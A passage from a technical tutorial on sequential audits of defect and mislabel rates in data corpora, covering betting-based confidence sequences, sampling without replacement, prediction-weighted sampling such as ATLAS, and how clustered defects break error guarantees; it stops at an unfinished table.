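after n items with d defects. This average may not look like a series of bets, but it is the capital of a gambler who puts a share (d + 1)/(n + 2) on "defective" each time, with d and n counted before the new item. The first bet is half and half. After one clean item the gambler puts a third on "defective", then a quarter, and so on. If all 500 items are clean, the shares placed on "clean" multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 500/501 = 1/501. The capital is then 1/(501(1 − m)⁵⁰⁰), and it has reached 20 for every m above 1.8%.

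The upper bound is three times the fixed-sample one because the gambler lost so much money betting on defects that never appeared. A gambler who expected a clean corpus could bet everything on "clean" every time. The capital would then be (1 − m)⁻⁵⁰⁰, which reaches 20 when m is exactly the fixed-sample bound of 0.60%. This bound is valid at any stopping time, so the freedom to stop does not seem to loosen it here.

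However, the first defect wipes out the capital in every game, leaving the gambler nothing to bet with. If the first defect comes at item 30, the 29 clean items before it have ruled out rates above 9.8%, and the bound stays there even if the next 10,000 items are clean. At a true rate of only 0.1%, about 40% of audits find a defect within the first 500 items.

A cautious gambler can put half of the starting dollar into each strategy and add up the winnings. The table shows the resulting upper bounds.

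| Basis of the 95% upper bound | 500 clean items | 500 items, one defective (item 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size fixed at 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% |
| Everything on "clean" | 0.60% | 9.8% |
| Bets spread evenly over all rates | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Half the capital on each of these two strategies | 0.73% | 2.5% |

In either case, the worst outcome of the split is that one half is lost and the other must grow 40-fold, from 50 cents to 20 dollars, instead of 20-fold. This requires few extra checks when a candidate is far from the truth, because capital then grows exponentially. An auditor should therefore bet mainly on the rates that seem likely but keep some capital on the others. Saha and Ramdas (2024) warn in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that a single factor near zero can ruin the whole product in a likelihood-ratio test.

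Ready-made strategies follow the same principle. Ryu and Wornell use an average that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%, which lowers the bound after 500 clean items to 1.3%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the capital equally between betting that the rate is higher than m and betting that it is lower, and never stake more than half or three quarters of the maximum. Their stakes grow when results so far have varied little, and shrink as the sample gets larger.

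### Sampling without replacement

So far the corpus has been so large that removing a few hundred items changes nothing. In a smaller corpus, the odds have to follow the conditional defect rate, as in the version of Wald's test for draws without replacement. Suppose a corpus of N items has a candidate defect rate m, and S defects have appeared in t draws. If m is right, Nm − S defects are left among N − t items, so the next draw is defective with probability

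$$m_{t+1}=\frac{Nm-S}{N-t}$$

Before every draw, the auditor replaces m in the odds with this rate and can leave the stakes unchanged. With 1,000 items and a candidate rate of 1%, the conditional rate reaches 2% after 500 clean draws. Another clean item is then stronger evidence against the candidate than the first was, and a bet on it pays slightly more.

Some candidates become impossible as the auditor checks more items. If four defects have turned up and 20 items are left, the corpus must contain between 4 and 24 defects. When t = N, the only candidate left is the number of defects found, so the interval shrinks to a point. An interval based on independent draws would not shrink to a point even after the auditor had checked the entire corpus.

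The odds for each draw must use the conditional rate that held just before that draw. Ryu and Wornell instead apply the latest conditional rate to all past draws, and report tighter intervals than an earlier method gives. But the capital is then not a test martingale. Suppose a corpus has two items, one of them defective, and the auditor draws the defective one first. The conditional rate for the true candidate is now 0/1 = 0, and at that rate the defect would have been impossible. Under their formula the capital becomes infinite, so the auditor rejects the true rate after one draw. The same happens if the auditor draws the clean item first.

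### The prior-posterior ratio

The earlier method is from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. It gives a valid confidence sequence for a finite corpus in a few lines of calculation:

1. Give every possible number of defects M, from 0 to N, a prior probability π₀(M). With no information, make them all equal.
2. After t draws, use Bayes' rule and the hypergeometric distribution to work out the posterior probability πₜ(M).
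3. Keep every M for which the ratio π₀(M)/πₜ(M) is below 1/alpha.

The method rules out a candidate number of defects, M, once the data have made it 20 times less probable than it was at the start. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of M's prior probability to its posterior probability equals the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by their probability if the corpus contains M defects. This is again a likelihood ratio averaged over alternatives, and for the true M it is a test martingale. If all values of M have equal prior probability, the method is equivalent to the gambler betting a fraction (S + 1)/(t + 2) on "defective" after finding S defects in t checks, at the odds for a finite corpus.

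The calculation is Bayesian, but the guarantee comes from the random order of the draws and holds for any prior that gives every M some probability and doesn't depend on the data. A prior concentrated near the truth gives narrower intervals. A badly wrong one gives wider intervals, but they are still valid and still shrink to a point. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend giving every M equal probability when nothing is known about the rate. The interval depends only on the totals, so it is the same whether one annotator checks ten items in turn or ten annotators check one each.

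After 500 clean draws from a corpus of 1,000 items, the upper limit is 13 defects, or 1.3%, compared with 1.8% for a very large corpus. This gain disappears quickly as the corpus grows. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that, for their related Hoeffding-type bounds, the gain is negligible when the sample is no larger than about the square root of the number of items in the corpus, which is 1,000 for a million items.

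### Comparison with Hoeffding and Serfling

Older bounds for fixed samples are simpler still. Hoeffding's interval, from 1963, is the sample share plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The bound is valid with or without replacement, but it doesn't narrow to a point when n reaches N. Serfling corrected this in 1974 by replacing n with n/(1 − (n−1)/N), as *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) recounts. Both bounds assume only that each observation lies between 0 and 1, so they must be wide enough for the most variable case, a defect rate of 50%. At a rate of 1%, the standard deviation of a single check is a fifth of what it is at 50%. The next table compares 95% intervals after 500 checks, with equal prior probabilities for the prior-posterior ratio.

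| Corpus and method | No defects | 50 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Very large corpus, Hoeffding | 0–6.1% | 3.9–16.1% |
| Very large corpus, prior-posterior ratio | 0–1.8% | 5.9–15.5% |
| 1,000 items, Serfling | 0–4.3% | 5.7–14.3% |
| 1,000 items, prior-posterior ratio | 0–1.3% | 7.1–13.9% |

The prior-posterior intervals are narrower in all of these cases, even though they are valid whenever checking stops, while the other two are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. The advantage is largest for rare defects and can reverse for common ones. With 250 defects in 500 checks of a very large corpus, Hoeffding's interval is narrower, at ±6.1 points against ±7.6. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' label audits, the prior-posterior method needed 4,021 checks to reach ±2 points on one dataset, against 4,154 for Serfling's, but 435 against 4,670 on another where wrong labels were much rarer.

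Hoeffding's bound is a weak baseline, however. For 50 defects in a fixed sample of 500, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 7.5% to 13.0%, a little over half as wide as the prior-posterior interval. The prior-posterior interval is wider because it must remain valid whenever checking stops. A better choice of stakes can reduce the difference but not remove it. With the best stakes, the width of a confidence sequence shrinks like √(ln ln t / t), slightly more slowly than the 1/√n of a fixed sample.

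Bernstein-type bounds adapt to the variance and suit checks that return a score between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating, for which exact binomial or hypergeometric probabilities are not available. Betting also works with such scores. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) proves that, when sampling without replacement, betting intervals are in the limit never wider than the Bernstein-type intervals built from the same bets.

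### When to use a test and when an interval

An auditor who only has to accept or reject a delivery, based on rates p0 and p1 agreed beforehand, should normally use a test. Wald's SPRT can end in acceptance or rejection, but Saha and Ramdas explain that many newer anytime-valid tests stop only to reject.

The SPRT also needs fewer checks because it bets only on a 3% defect rate against 1%, and on 1% against 3%, with no bets on other rates. With a 10% limit on missed detections, it accepts a corpus after 111 clean items. A 90% confidence sequence with evenly spread bets needs 259 clean items before its upper limit falls below 3%.

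An interval is better when the threshold isn't settled. The error rates of an SPRT apply only to the p0 and p1 chosen at the start, so an auditor who changes them after seeing some results loses the guarantee. A confidence sequence has no thresholds, so after looking at the data, one buyer can check whether the rate is below 2% and another whether it is below 5%. A hypothesis such as "at most 1% defective" is rejected once the interval excludes every rate in that range. The evidence against the hypothesis is the smallest capital among all the rates it allows. This minimum is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that never exceeds a test martingale, whichever of those rates is the true one.

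Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate this with an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 of them green. Their confidence sequence rejected the hypothesis "at most 550 green" after 260 draws. They used the same draws to test "at most 650 green", which is true, and never rejected it.

The auditor can also combine the two methods, because a confidence sequence remains valid under the SPRT's stopping rule. The SPRT determines whether to accept or reject the corpus, and the confidence sequence gives a range of defect rates to report with that decision. The range can be wide. For a very large corpus rejected after three defects in 22 items, the 95% interval with evenly spread bets runs from 1.2% to 44%. For one accepted after 111 clean items, it runs from 0 to 6.7%, so it still includes the unacceptable rate of 3%. An auditor who needs a narrower range can keep checking items.

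## Can predictions about which items are bad reduce the checking without spoiling the guarantee?

An auditor often has some idea where the defects are before checking anything. In RVL-CDIP, for example, letters are much more likely than résumés to have a wrong label, and a trained model's predictions may differ more from some labels than from others. Drawing every item with equal probability doesn't use this information. But a sample of suspicious items overestimates the defect rate, as ImageNet-Hard showed. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) describes this as selection bias and corrects it with inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. The auditor draws suspicious items more often but gives each one less weight when estimating the defect rate.

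### Two groups

Suppose a model marks 100,000 of a corpus's million items as suspicious. The auditor takes half the draws from these and half from the other 900,000. Each suspicious item is then five times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform draw, so a defect there counts as 1/5. Each of the other items is 1/1.8 times as likely, so a defect there counts as 1.8. Clean items count as zero. The estimated defect rate is the sum of these values divided by the number of checks.

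The table shows what happens on average if the model's suspicions are right, and if they are wrong.

| | Suspicions right | Suspicions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defects among the 100,000 suspicious items | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects among the other 900,000 | 9,000 | 38,000 |
| True defect rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Unweighted share of defects in the sample | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Weighted estimate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
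| Checks for the same precision, compared with uniform draws | 45% fewer | 79% more |

The weighted estimate is right on average in both cases because the selection probability cancels out. A group that makes up a tenth of the corpus and gets half the draws has a weight of 0.1/0.5, so on average it adds 0.5 × (0.1/0.5) = 0.1 times its defect rate to the estimate. It would add the same average amount if it got 1% or 99% of the draws. Wrong suspicions make the estimate much noisier, but they don't bias it.

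The cancellation fails if a group gets no draws. An auditor who checked only suspicious items would estimate 3.0% for the first corpus and 0.1% for the second, however many they checked. They could not tell from the suspicious group whether the other 900,000 items were all clean or all defective. So every unchecked item must keep a positive chance of selection.

Giving every item even a tiny chance of being drawn removes the bias, but a tiny chance means many more checks. If the auditor takes only 1% of the draws from the larger group, a single defect there counts as 90. When betting that the defect rate is below 5%, the auditor must keep the stakes small enough that such a defect wouldn't wipe out the money, so winnings grow slowly. With uniform draws, it takes 59 clean items in a row to reach the usual threshold of 20 dollars and rule out a rate of 5%. With half the draws from each group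 it takes 107, and with 1% from the larger group it takes about 5,400.

### Financial audits

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines these weights with test martingales to estimate what fraction of the money in a company's N reported transactions is misstated, within a set margin and with a set confidence. The name comes from risk-limiting election audits, which test an announced result and give every ballot the same weight. The financial version instead estimates an amount and weights each transaction by its value.

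They prove that the capital from betting on weighted results is a test martingale for any selection probabilities. The auditor may change the probabilities after every check, as long as she fixes them before the next draw. Ideally, the chance of drawing a transaction would be proportional to the amount misstated in it. Every weighted result would then equal the total misstatement, so there would be no sampling error. The auditor doesn't know those amounts in advance, but might have a model that predicts them.

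Using the model's scores as selection probabilities works well only if the auditor knows in advance how wrong the scores can be. Otherwise, a transaction with a score near zero may turn out to be badly misstated and get an enormous weight. In the simulations of this approach, every score was within 10% of the true value. Scores for defects in a corpus can't realistically meet this condition. A clean item has a true value of zero, so its score would have to be exactly zero, and the scores would already identify every defect.

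For scores of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues use control variates. The auditor draws transactions without regard to the scores. After each check, the auditor adjusts the result by a multiple of the difference between the transaction's score and the average score expected from that draw. The adjustment is zero on average, so it can't cause bias. If high scores go with large misstatements, it cancels much of the random variation from sampling. The auditor sets the multiple from earlier results, and it shrinks towards zero if the scores are useless.

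### How ATLAS works

ATLAS, the label-auditing method of Lin and colleagues, uses predictions both to choose which items to check and to correct the results. They developed it for biodiversity credits, which companies buy to pay landowners for conservation. The payments depend on which animals appear in photographs from automatic cameras. In data from Kenya, wrong labels raised one measure of diversity from 4.94 to 8.16.

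The auditor first divides the corpus into strata, which are groups of items that share something known in advance, such as the submitted label. Each check then has four steps:

1. Predict the defect rate ê in every stratum from the results so far. Add the defects already found to those predicted among unchecked items, and divide by N to get a predicted rate p̂ for the whole corpus.
2. Choose a stratum g at random, with probability π_g.
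3. Draw one of its M_g unchecked items, each with equal probability.
4. Check the item, set x to 1 if it is defective and 0 if it is clean, and calculate

$$Z=\hat p+\frac{M_g}{N\pi_g}\,(x-\hat e_g)$$

The term in brackets is the residual, the difference between the result and the prediction. The fraction before it is the inverse-probability weight.

Suppose the auditor of the million items correctly predicts defect rates of 30% in the suspicious group and 1% in the other, so p̂ is 3.9%, and again takes half the draws from each group. A defective suspicious item gives Z = 0.039 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 17.9%, and a clean one gives −2.1%. In the other group, a defective item gives 182.1% and a clean one 2.1%. Over the random draws, Z averages 3.9%, even though −2.1% and 182.1% are impossible as defect rates.

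The average is right even if the predictions are wrong. Averaged over all possible draws, the weighted residual equals the true number of defects among the unchecked items minus the predicted number, divided by N. Adding this to p̂ cancels the predicted number and leaves the true rate. Lin and colleagues prove this for every possible set of true labels, provided the auditor fixes the predictions and probabilities before the draw and every stratum with unchecked items has a positive probability.

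The auditor then bets on Z. For each candidate rate m there are two games, one that profits if the true rate is above m and one that profits if it is below:

$$1+\lambda^{+}(Z-m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\lambda^{-}(Z-m)$$

Each check multiplies the capital in the two games by these factors. If m is the true rate, Z averages m and both factors average 1, so both games are test martingales. The auditor rejects m when the capital in either game reaches 2/alpha, which limits the total risk of rejecting the true rate to alpha. The stakes λ must be small enough that no result can make the capital negative.

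Strata also let the auditor safely use a label such as "letter", which must not influence the stakes once the item is drawn. In ATLAS, the auditor uses such labels before the draw to set the predictions and selection probabilities, and the weights account for this.

### Uncertain items, not the worst ones

If the predictions are exact, the variance of Z is lowest when each stratum's selection probability is proportional to its remaining size times the standard deviation of its results. Jerzy Neyman found this rule for surveys in 1934. For defects, the standard deviation is √(ê(1−ê)), which is largest when the predicted defect rate ê is 50% and zero when it is 0 or 100%. So the auditor should concentrate on strata where the next result is hard to predict, and make few checks in a stratum where nearly every item is defective.

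In the example with accurate suspicions, this rule takes 34% of the draws from the suspicious group. It needs 51% fewer checks than uniform draws without predictions to reach the same precision. Using the predictions but keeping the draws uniform would reduce the number of checks by 20%.

Without the prediction term, drawing from each group in proportion to the defects expected there would give a variance of p(1−p), the same as uniform draws. The suspicious group would get 77% of the draws, but the high weight of defects in the other group would cancel the whole benefit. The two variances are equal for any set of groups.

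The predictions are poor at first, so ATLAS doesn't rely entirely on the rule. In the tests on mislabel rates, 30% of the selection probability followed the remaining size of each stratum and 70% followed size times predicted uncertainty. No weight can then exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however confident the predictions are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) makes a similar compromise but sets the proportions from the data, moving towards uniform sampling when it estimates that the uncertainty scores are poor. It addresses a problem with the method in *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), which collects labels mainly where a model is unsure. With poor scores, that method can give wider intervals than uniform sampling.

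### Tests on four datasets

Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on datasets that already had corrected labels, so they could simulate 100 audits of each and compare the results with the true rate. They treated the experts' corrections as the truth, although experts also make mistakes. The four datasets were 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya; CIFAR-10N (50,000 small photographs labelled by human annotators); 30,908 of the ImageNet images that Volkov and colleagues re-annotated; and CleanCoNLL (301,353 words and punctuation marks from news articles, tagged to show names). Each audit stopped when the 95.5% interval was within ±2 percentage points or after 5,000 checks.

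The table shows the median number of checks. "Control variates" and "draws by score" are Shekhar and colleagues' two methods, which we apply here with equal value for every item.

| Dataset (share of wrong labels) | ATLAS | ATLAS, uniform draws | Control variates | Draws by score | Prior-posterior ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (about 18%) | 603 | 814 | 2,016 | over 5,000 | 4,021 |
| CIFAR-10N (17%) | 790 | 980 | 2,404 | over 5,000 | 4,035 |
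| ImageNet (8.1%) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,631 | 1,671 | 2,216 |
| CleanCoNLL (1.2%) | 281 | 293 | 233 | 1,575 | 435 |

For the Kenyan records, ATLAS needed 603 checks and the prior-posterior ratio needed 4,021, a reduction of 85%. Part of this saving comes from the stakes, which ATLAS sets for an audit of about 800 checks, whereas the prior-posterior ratio with equal priors spreads its bets over all rates. With these stakes, ATLAS took about 2,450 checks even when the predictions stayed at 50% for every stratum, which makes them useless. Learning the defect rate of each stratum reduced this to 814 with uniform draws. Drawing uncertain items more often saved only the last 211 checks.

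Unequal draws reduced checking by 26% on the Kenyan records, 19% on CIFAR-10N, 9% on ImageNet and 4% on CleanCoNLL. They help most when strata differ widely in uncertainty and the auditor can find out which strata are more uncertain. The ImageNet audit had 964 strata, one for each submitted label, so its 1,394 checks averaged fewer than two per stratum. In CIFAR-10N, the strata also depended on whether two other annotators agreed with the label. That information was very useful, but the number of checks doesn't include the work of collecting it.

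On CleanCoNLL, the control-variate method had the lowest median number of checks, 233. However, 25 of its 100 audits had not reached the target after 5,000 checks, while all 100 ATLAS audits reached it within that limit. An auditor who can make only a fixed number of checks would probably prefer ATLAS there despite its higher median.

A fixed random sample, with the usual normal approximation, would need 1,481 checks for Kenya, 1,434 for CIFAR-10N, 748 for ImageNet and 119 for CleanCoNLL. The predictions therefore saved more checks than the option to stop at any time added on Kenya and CIFAR-10N, but not on ImageNet or CleanCoNLL.

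ATLAS can audit quantities other than the defect rate, such as a diversity score. Labelling cattle as lions raises that score far more than confusing two common antelopes does, so the auditor can sample more from strata where corrections would change the score most. Estimating the diversity of the Kenyan records to within 5% took a median of 1,625 checks, compared with 2,550 with uniform draws. Intervals derived from the prior-posterior ratio did not reach that precision within 10,000 checks in any audit.

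### When the predictions are wrong

Lin and colleagues also deliberately spoiled the predictions. With the Kenyan records, doubling the log-odds of the predicted rates made them more extreme and reduced the saving from unequal draws from 26% to 8%. Multiplying the log-odds by four made ATLAS 43% slower than uniform draws. In another test, they reversed the ranking of the strata, so the auditor favoured those with the least uncertainty. Reversing it for only the first 100 checks made the audit 17% slower than uniform draws, because the early choices had a lasting effect. When they reversed it throughout, the median rose to 4,441 checks and 35 of 100 audits missed the target.

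The intervals remained valid, as the theorem implies. Depending on the variant, the interval contained the true rate at all 5,000 checks in 91 to 99 of 100 audits. The guarantee is at least 95.5% on average, and chance could produce a figure as low as 91 among several groups of 100 audits.

The starting prediction matters less, unless it is extreme. Initial error rates between 20% and 80% led to medians of 603 to 631 checks. Assuming at the start that every label was right raised the median to 2,352.

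The Bayesian intervals mentioned earlier make the guarantee itself depend on predictions. In this variant of ATLAS, the auditor uses a statistical model to fill in all the unchecked labels 400 times, calculates the diversity score each time, and takes the range of the middle 95.5%. This needed a median of only 250 checks for the Kenyan diversity score, instead of 1,625. The true score was inside the final interval in 96 of 100 audits, but inside every interval in only 71. That is a poor result given that the auditor calculated only seven intervals in a typical audit, one every 25 checks starting at check 100.

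In the main version of ATLAS, bad predictions make the checking take longer. In the Bayesian variant, they can also make the interval wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the interval alone.

### Predictions for a stream of items

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction to the bets themselves. They consider items that arrive one at a time, each with some cheap information and a true label that is expensive to obtain. A model predicts the label of every item, and the auditor checks each item with some probability π. Let e(y) be the factor by which the capital would change if the auditor knew the true label y, and e(ŷ) the factor for the predicted label. The auditor multiplies the capital by

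$$e(\hat y)\ \text{ if unchecked}\qquad\text{or}\qquad e(\hat y)+\frac{e(y)-e(\hat y)}{\pi}\ \text{ if checked}$$

On average this equals e(y), so the capital remains a test martingale if it would have been one with every item checked. Unchecked items also change the capital, unlike in ATLAS. But if the auditor checks only 0.5% of items, the correction is 200 times the difference between the two factors. The stakes must then be so small that the lowest possible factor is at least 99.5% of the highest, or the capital could go negative.

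Csillag and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the type of forest cover from map data. They tested whether its error rate stayed below a set limit while checking about 0.5% of the labels. In one stream they left the labels unchanged, and no method raised an alarm. In another they poisoned more and more labels over time. Their method detected the change much sooner than a test that used the same checked labels but ignored the unchecked items. Treating the predictions as true labels was faster still, but it raised the alarm before the error rate had passed the limit.

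This is encouraging for audits of poisoned data, but the poisoning was meant to simulate gradual change. Nobody chose the labels to distort the predictions or mislead the auditor. The test also concerned the error rate of a forest model, not the share of poisoned items in a corpus.

### Estimates without any checks

Some methods are designed to avoid checking altogether, such as the label-swap audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The audit needs only a trained model and its labeled training items, and it takes less than half a minute for 5,000 images.

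For each item, the auditor calculates the gradient, which shows how training on that item would change each of the model's parameters. If the model has memorised a wrong label, the gradient is small, but its pattern across the parameters still reflects both the image and the label. A cat labelled "dog" therefore gives a pattern typical of neither class. The auditor finds the other class whose average pattern is most similar to the item's, recalculates the gradient with that class as the label, and flags the item if the new label fits better. The share of flagged items is the estimated error rate.

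This share can be far from the truth. Li and colleagues give the exact relation, where recall is the share of wrong labels that get flagged and precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong:

$$\text{flagged share}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

In one version of CIFAR-10N, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The fully trained model flagged 28.9% of the labels, with a recall of about 72% and a precision of 97%. On most text datasets with about 40% wrong labels, the flagged share was only 1% to 12%. The flagged share can also be too high. After two rounds of training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the model flagged 9% or 10% of the labels although all of them were right, because it hadn't yet learned every class.

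Li and colleagues describe the share of items flagged using a fully trained model as a lower bound on the true rate. This holds only if recall is lower than precision, which they could confirm because they knew the true labels. An auditor who doesn't know them would have to check some items. The audit gives one estimate and a list of suspects, with no interval and no limit on the probability of error. Confident learning, an older method that trains extra models and compares their predictions with the labels, came closer to the true rate on average (it flagged 93% of that rate, against 74%), but its flagged share has no such guarantee either. It flagged 4.6% of the labels in the clean version of CIFAR-100.

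Better algorithms cannot fully solve this problem. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that the probability that a true label turns into a wrong one generally cannot be worked out from noisy labels without further assumptions. Suppose a corpus has many photographs that look alike, 70% labelled "husky" and 30% "wolf". They may all be huskies, with 30% of the labels wrong, or the group may be mixed, with every label right. The photographs and labels are the same in both cases.

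The flags are still useful for choosing strata. In the CIFAR-10N example, 97% of flagged labels were wrong, as were about 16% of the others. An auditor who used "flagged" and "not flagged" as two strata, with accurate predictions and Neyman's rule, would need about 61% fewer checks than with a simple random sample of the same precision. Only 15% of the checks would go to flagged items, which make up 29% of the corpus, because the auditor can already be fairly sure their labels are wrong.

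## Do the guarantees hold when the sampled items are correlated?

Defects often come in groups. One careless annotator can mislabel a whole batch, one bad website can supply thousands of pages, and every copy of a duplicated page has the same fault. A sequential test keeps its stated error rates however the defects are arranged, as long as the auditor draws single items uniformly at random. If the auditor takes whole files or reads consecutive items, the actual error rates can be far from the stated ones.

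### Random draws from a clustered corpus

Clustering of defects does not change the false alarm rate when the auditor draws individual items at random without replacement. Suppose a corpus has a million items in 100,000 files of ten. In 1,000 of the files every item is defective, and the rest are clean, so the defect rate is 1%. A second corpus of the same size also has 10,000 defects, but no more than one per file. Every order of the million items is equally likely, so the probability of any series of results depends only on the number of defects. The same test therefore has the same false alarm rate on both corpora.

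In about one in five audits of 225 items, two of the items come from the same file. This doesn't weaken the guarantees, because the next item is equally likely to be any of those not yet checked. The probability that it is defective depends only on how many items and defects are left, even if the auditor knows which file each earlier item came from. *Consecutive Sequential Probability Ratio Tests of Multiple Statistical Hypotheses* (Chen, 2012) proves error bounds for likelihood-ratio tests without assuming independence, and gives sampling without replacement as an example.

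Each duplicate counts as a separate item here. A faulty page that appears 1,000 times adds 1,000 defects to the corpus, and a random draw is 1,000 times as likely to select it as a page that appears once. If the auditor draws an exact copy of an item already checked, they can reuse the verdict.

### The exact condition

The argument for Wald's false alarm bound looked at one step of the likelihood ratio. Let q be the conditional defect rate of the next item. The ratio is then multiplied on average by

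$$q\,\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-q)\,\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}=1+\frac{(q-p_0)(p_1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

This is at most 1 exactly when q is at most p0. If q is at most p0 before every item, whatever the earlier results were, the probability of a false alarm is still at most 1/A. The argument does not require independence, so the conditional rate can change from item to item and depend on the past in any way, provided it never rises above p0.

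For missed detections the auditor needs the reverse. The reciprocal of the ratio is multiplied on average by

$$1+\frac{(p_1-q)(p_1-p_0)}{p_1(1-p_1)}$$

which is at most 1 exactly when q is at least p1. If the conditional rate never falls below p1, the probability of a missed detection is at most B.

The guarantees require more than a correct average rate. Suppose an auditor picks a random starting point and reads consecutive items. Each item in the corpus is about equally likely to be in the sample, so the share of defects is right on average over all starting points. But once a defect has turned up, the next item may come from the same careless annotator, and its conditional probability of being defective can be close to 100%.

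The same condition also limits the average length of the audit. In the test of 1% against 3%, if the conditional rate never exceeds 1%, the score falls by at least 0.00922 per item on average. The score can't end below the acceptance limit by more than the amount one clean item subtracts, so the audit is certain to end and takes at most 246 items on average. If the conditional rate never falls below 3%, the audit takes at most 303 items on average.

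Other properties require stronger assumptions. Wald's formula for the average number of items assumes that the score changes by the same average amount at every step, and the SPRT's optimality requires independent results. Without a limit on the conditional rate, the audit may also take a very long time. Suppose a faulty program damages every 55th record, a rate of 1.82%, and the auditor reads the records in order. Each run of 54 clean records lowers the score by 1.102, and the next defect raises it by 1.099. The auditor would accept only after about 18,300 records, compared with an average of about 330 for random draws at the same rate.

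### Ten items at a time

Sequential methods in machine learning often assume independence. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential tests to evaluate AI models on fewer benchmark questions, and the first assumption it lists is that observations are independent.

In an example with correlated items, the auditor again tests 1% against 3%, but draws blocks of ten items at random and checks each block from first to last. Every block is either entirely defective or entirely clean. At a defect rate of 1%, one block in a hundred is defective.

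Each defect adds 1.099 to the score, so a bad block adds enough to reach the rejection limit from any point between the limits. The auditor therefore rejects at the first bad block. If there isn't one, the auditor accepts at item 111, which is the first item of the twelfth block. Acceptance requires twelve clean blocks in a row. The probability of a false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{12}=11.4\%$$

instead of the intended 5%. If the true rate is 3%, the probability of a missed detection is 0.97¹², or 69%, instead of 10%.

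The reason is the conditional defect rate, which is 1% for the first item of a block but 100% for the other nine if the first is defective. After one complete block, the likelihood ratio averages 591, although it should average 1.

The next table repeats the calculation for other block sizes.

| Items per block | Clean blocks needed to accept | False alarm at 1% | Missed detection at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
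| 1 (independent) | – | 3.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23 | 20.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 12 | 11.4% | 69% |
| 20 | 6 | 5.9% | 83% |
| 50 | 3 | 3.0% | 91% |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0% | 97% |

False alarms become rarer as the blocks get larger, because the auditor sees fewer blocks before accepting and is less likely to draw a bad one. With blocks of 50, the false alarm rate is below 5% even though the conditional rate often exceeds 1%, so the condition is sufficient for the bound but not necessary. But audits with large blocks are of little use because of missed detections. With blocks of 200, the auditor sees a single block and nearly always accepts.

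The length of the audit does not indicate a problem. With blocks of ten, the audit always ends within 115 items, while an audit with independent draws takes 225 items on average at a rate of 1%, so the correlated audit seems to reach a clear verdict sooner.

A confidence sequence has the same weakness. The capital from betting against the true rate p is a test martingale only if each item's probability of being defective, given the items before it, equals p. A single bad block can therefore make the auditor rule out the true rate.

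### Intracluster correlation and the design effect

Real clusters are seldom all bad or all clean. Survey statisticians describe the degree of clustering by the intracluster correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the results of two items from the same cluster. It is 0 if the cluster makes no difference and 1 in the block example. If one item of a cluster is defective, another item of that cluster is defective with probability

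$$p+\rho\,(1-p)$$

At a defect rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.05 raises this probability to about 6%. When defects are rare, a small correlation can therefore violate the condition on the conditional rate by a wide margin.

The correlation also makes the sample share less precise. If the auditor checks n items in clusters of m, the variance of the share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

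The term in square brackets is the design effect. It comes from the covariances, because each item is correlated with the m − 1 others in its cluster. The usual correction for a sample of fixed size is to multiply the number of items by the design effect, as Fosgate does for studies of diagnostic tests. For blocks of ten with ρ = 1, the design effect is 10, so the fixed sample needed to test a rate of 1% against 3% grows from 390 items to 3,900, or 390 blocks.

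The design effect grows with cluster size. With ρ = 0.05, it is 1.1 for clusters of three, 1.45 for clusters of ten and 51 for files of 1,000 items, so a correlation that hardly matters when clusters are small can make almost all of the items in a large file redundant.

To correct an SPRT for correlation, the auditor could divide every change in the score by the design effect. This correction is exact when the items in each block are either all defective or all clean, because a bad block then counts as one defect and a clean block as one clean item. The auditor can't multiply the planned sample size by the design effect, because an SPRT has no planned sample size. Raising the limit on the number of items would have no effect in the block example, because the audit ends long before reaching it.

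Dividing the score by the design effect is only an approximate correction when items are partially correlated. Suppose the defect rate is 1%, half the defects are in blocks of ten items that are all defective, and the other half are scattered over the remaining blocks. The intracluster correlation is about 0.5, and the design effect is 5.5. After the score is divided by 5.5, the corresponding ratio still grows by an average of 0.7% per block, so it is not a test martingale and Wald's bound does not apply. The design effect describes only the variance, but a single extreme cluster can also stop a sequential test.

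### Error rates in health and pest surveys

No published study seems to have measured these error rates for whole files of training data. The closest evidence is from health surveys, where surveyors like to examine several people at each site because travel between sites is expensive. Olives, Pagano and colleagues (2009), in *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition*, simulated a version of Wald's test that is applied after each cluster of three children and stops after at most 67 clusters. One version used an acceptable malnutrition rate of 5% and an unacceptable rate of 10%. They aimed for at most 10% missed detections and 20% false alarms, and simulated 10,000 surveys for each combination of correlations.

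The table gives results for that version. The correlation between clusters applies to children from different clusters.

| Correlation within clusters | Correlation between clusters | Missed detections at 10% | False alarms at 5% | Average clusters at 10% / at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
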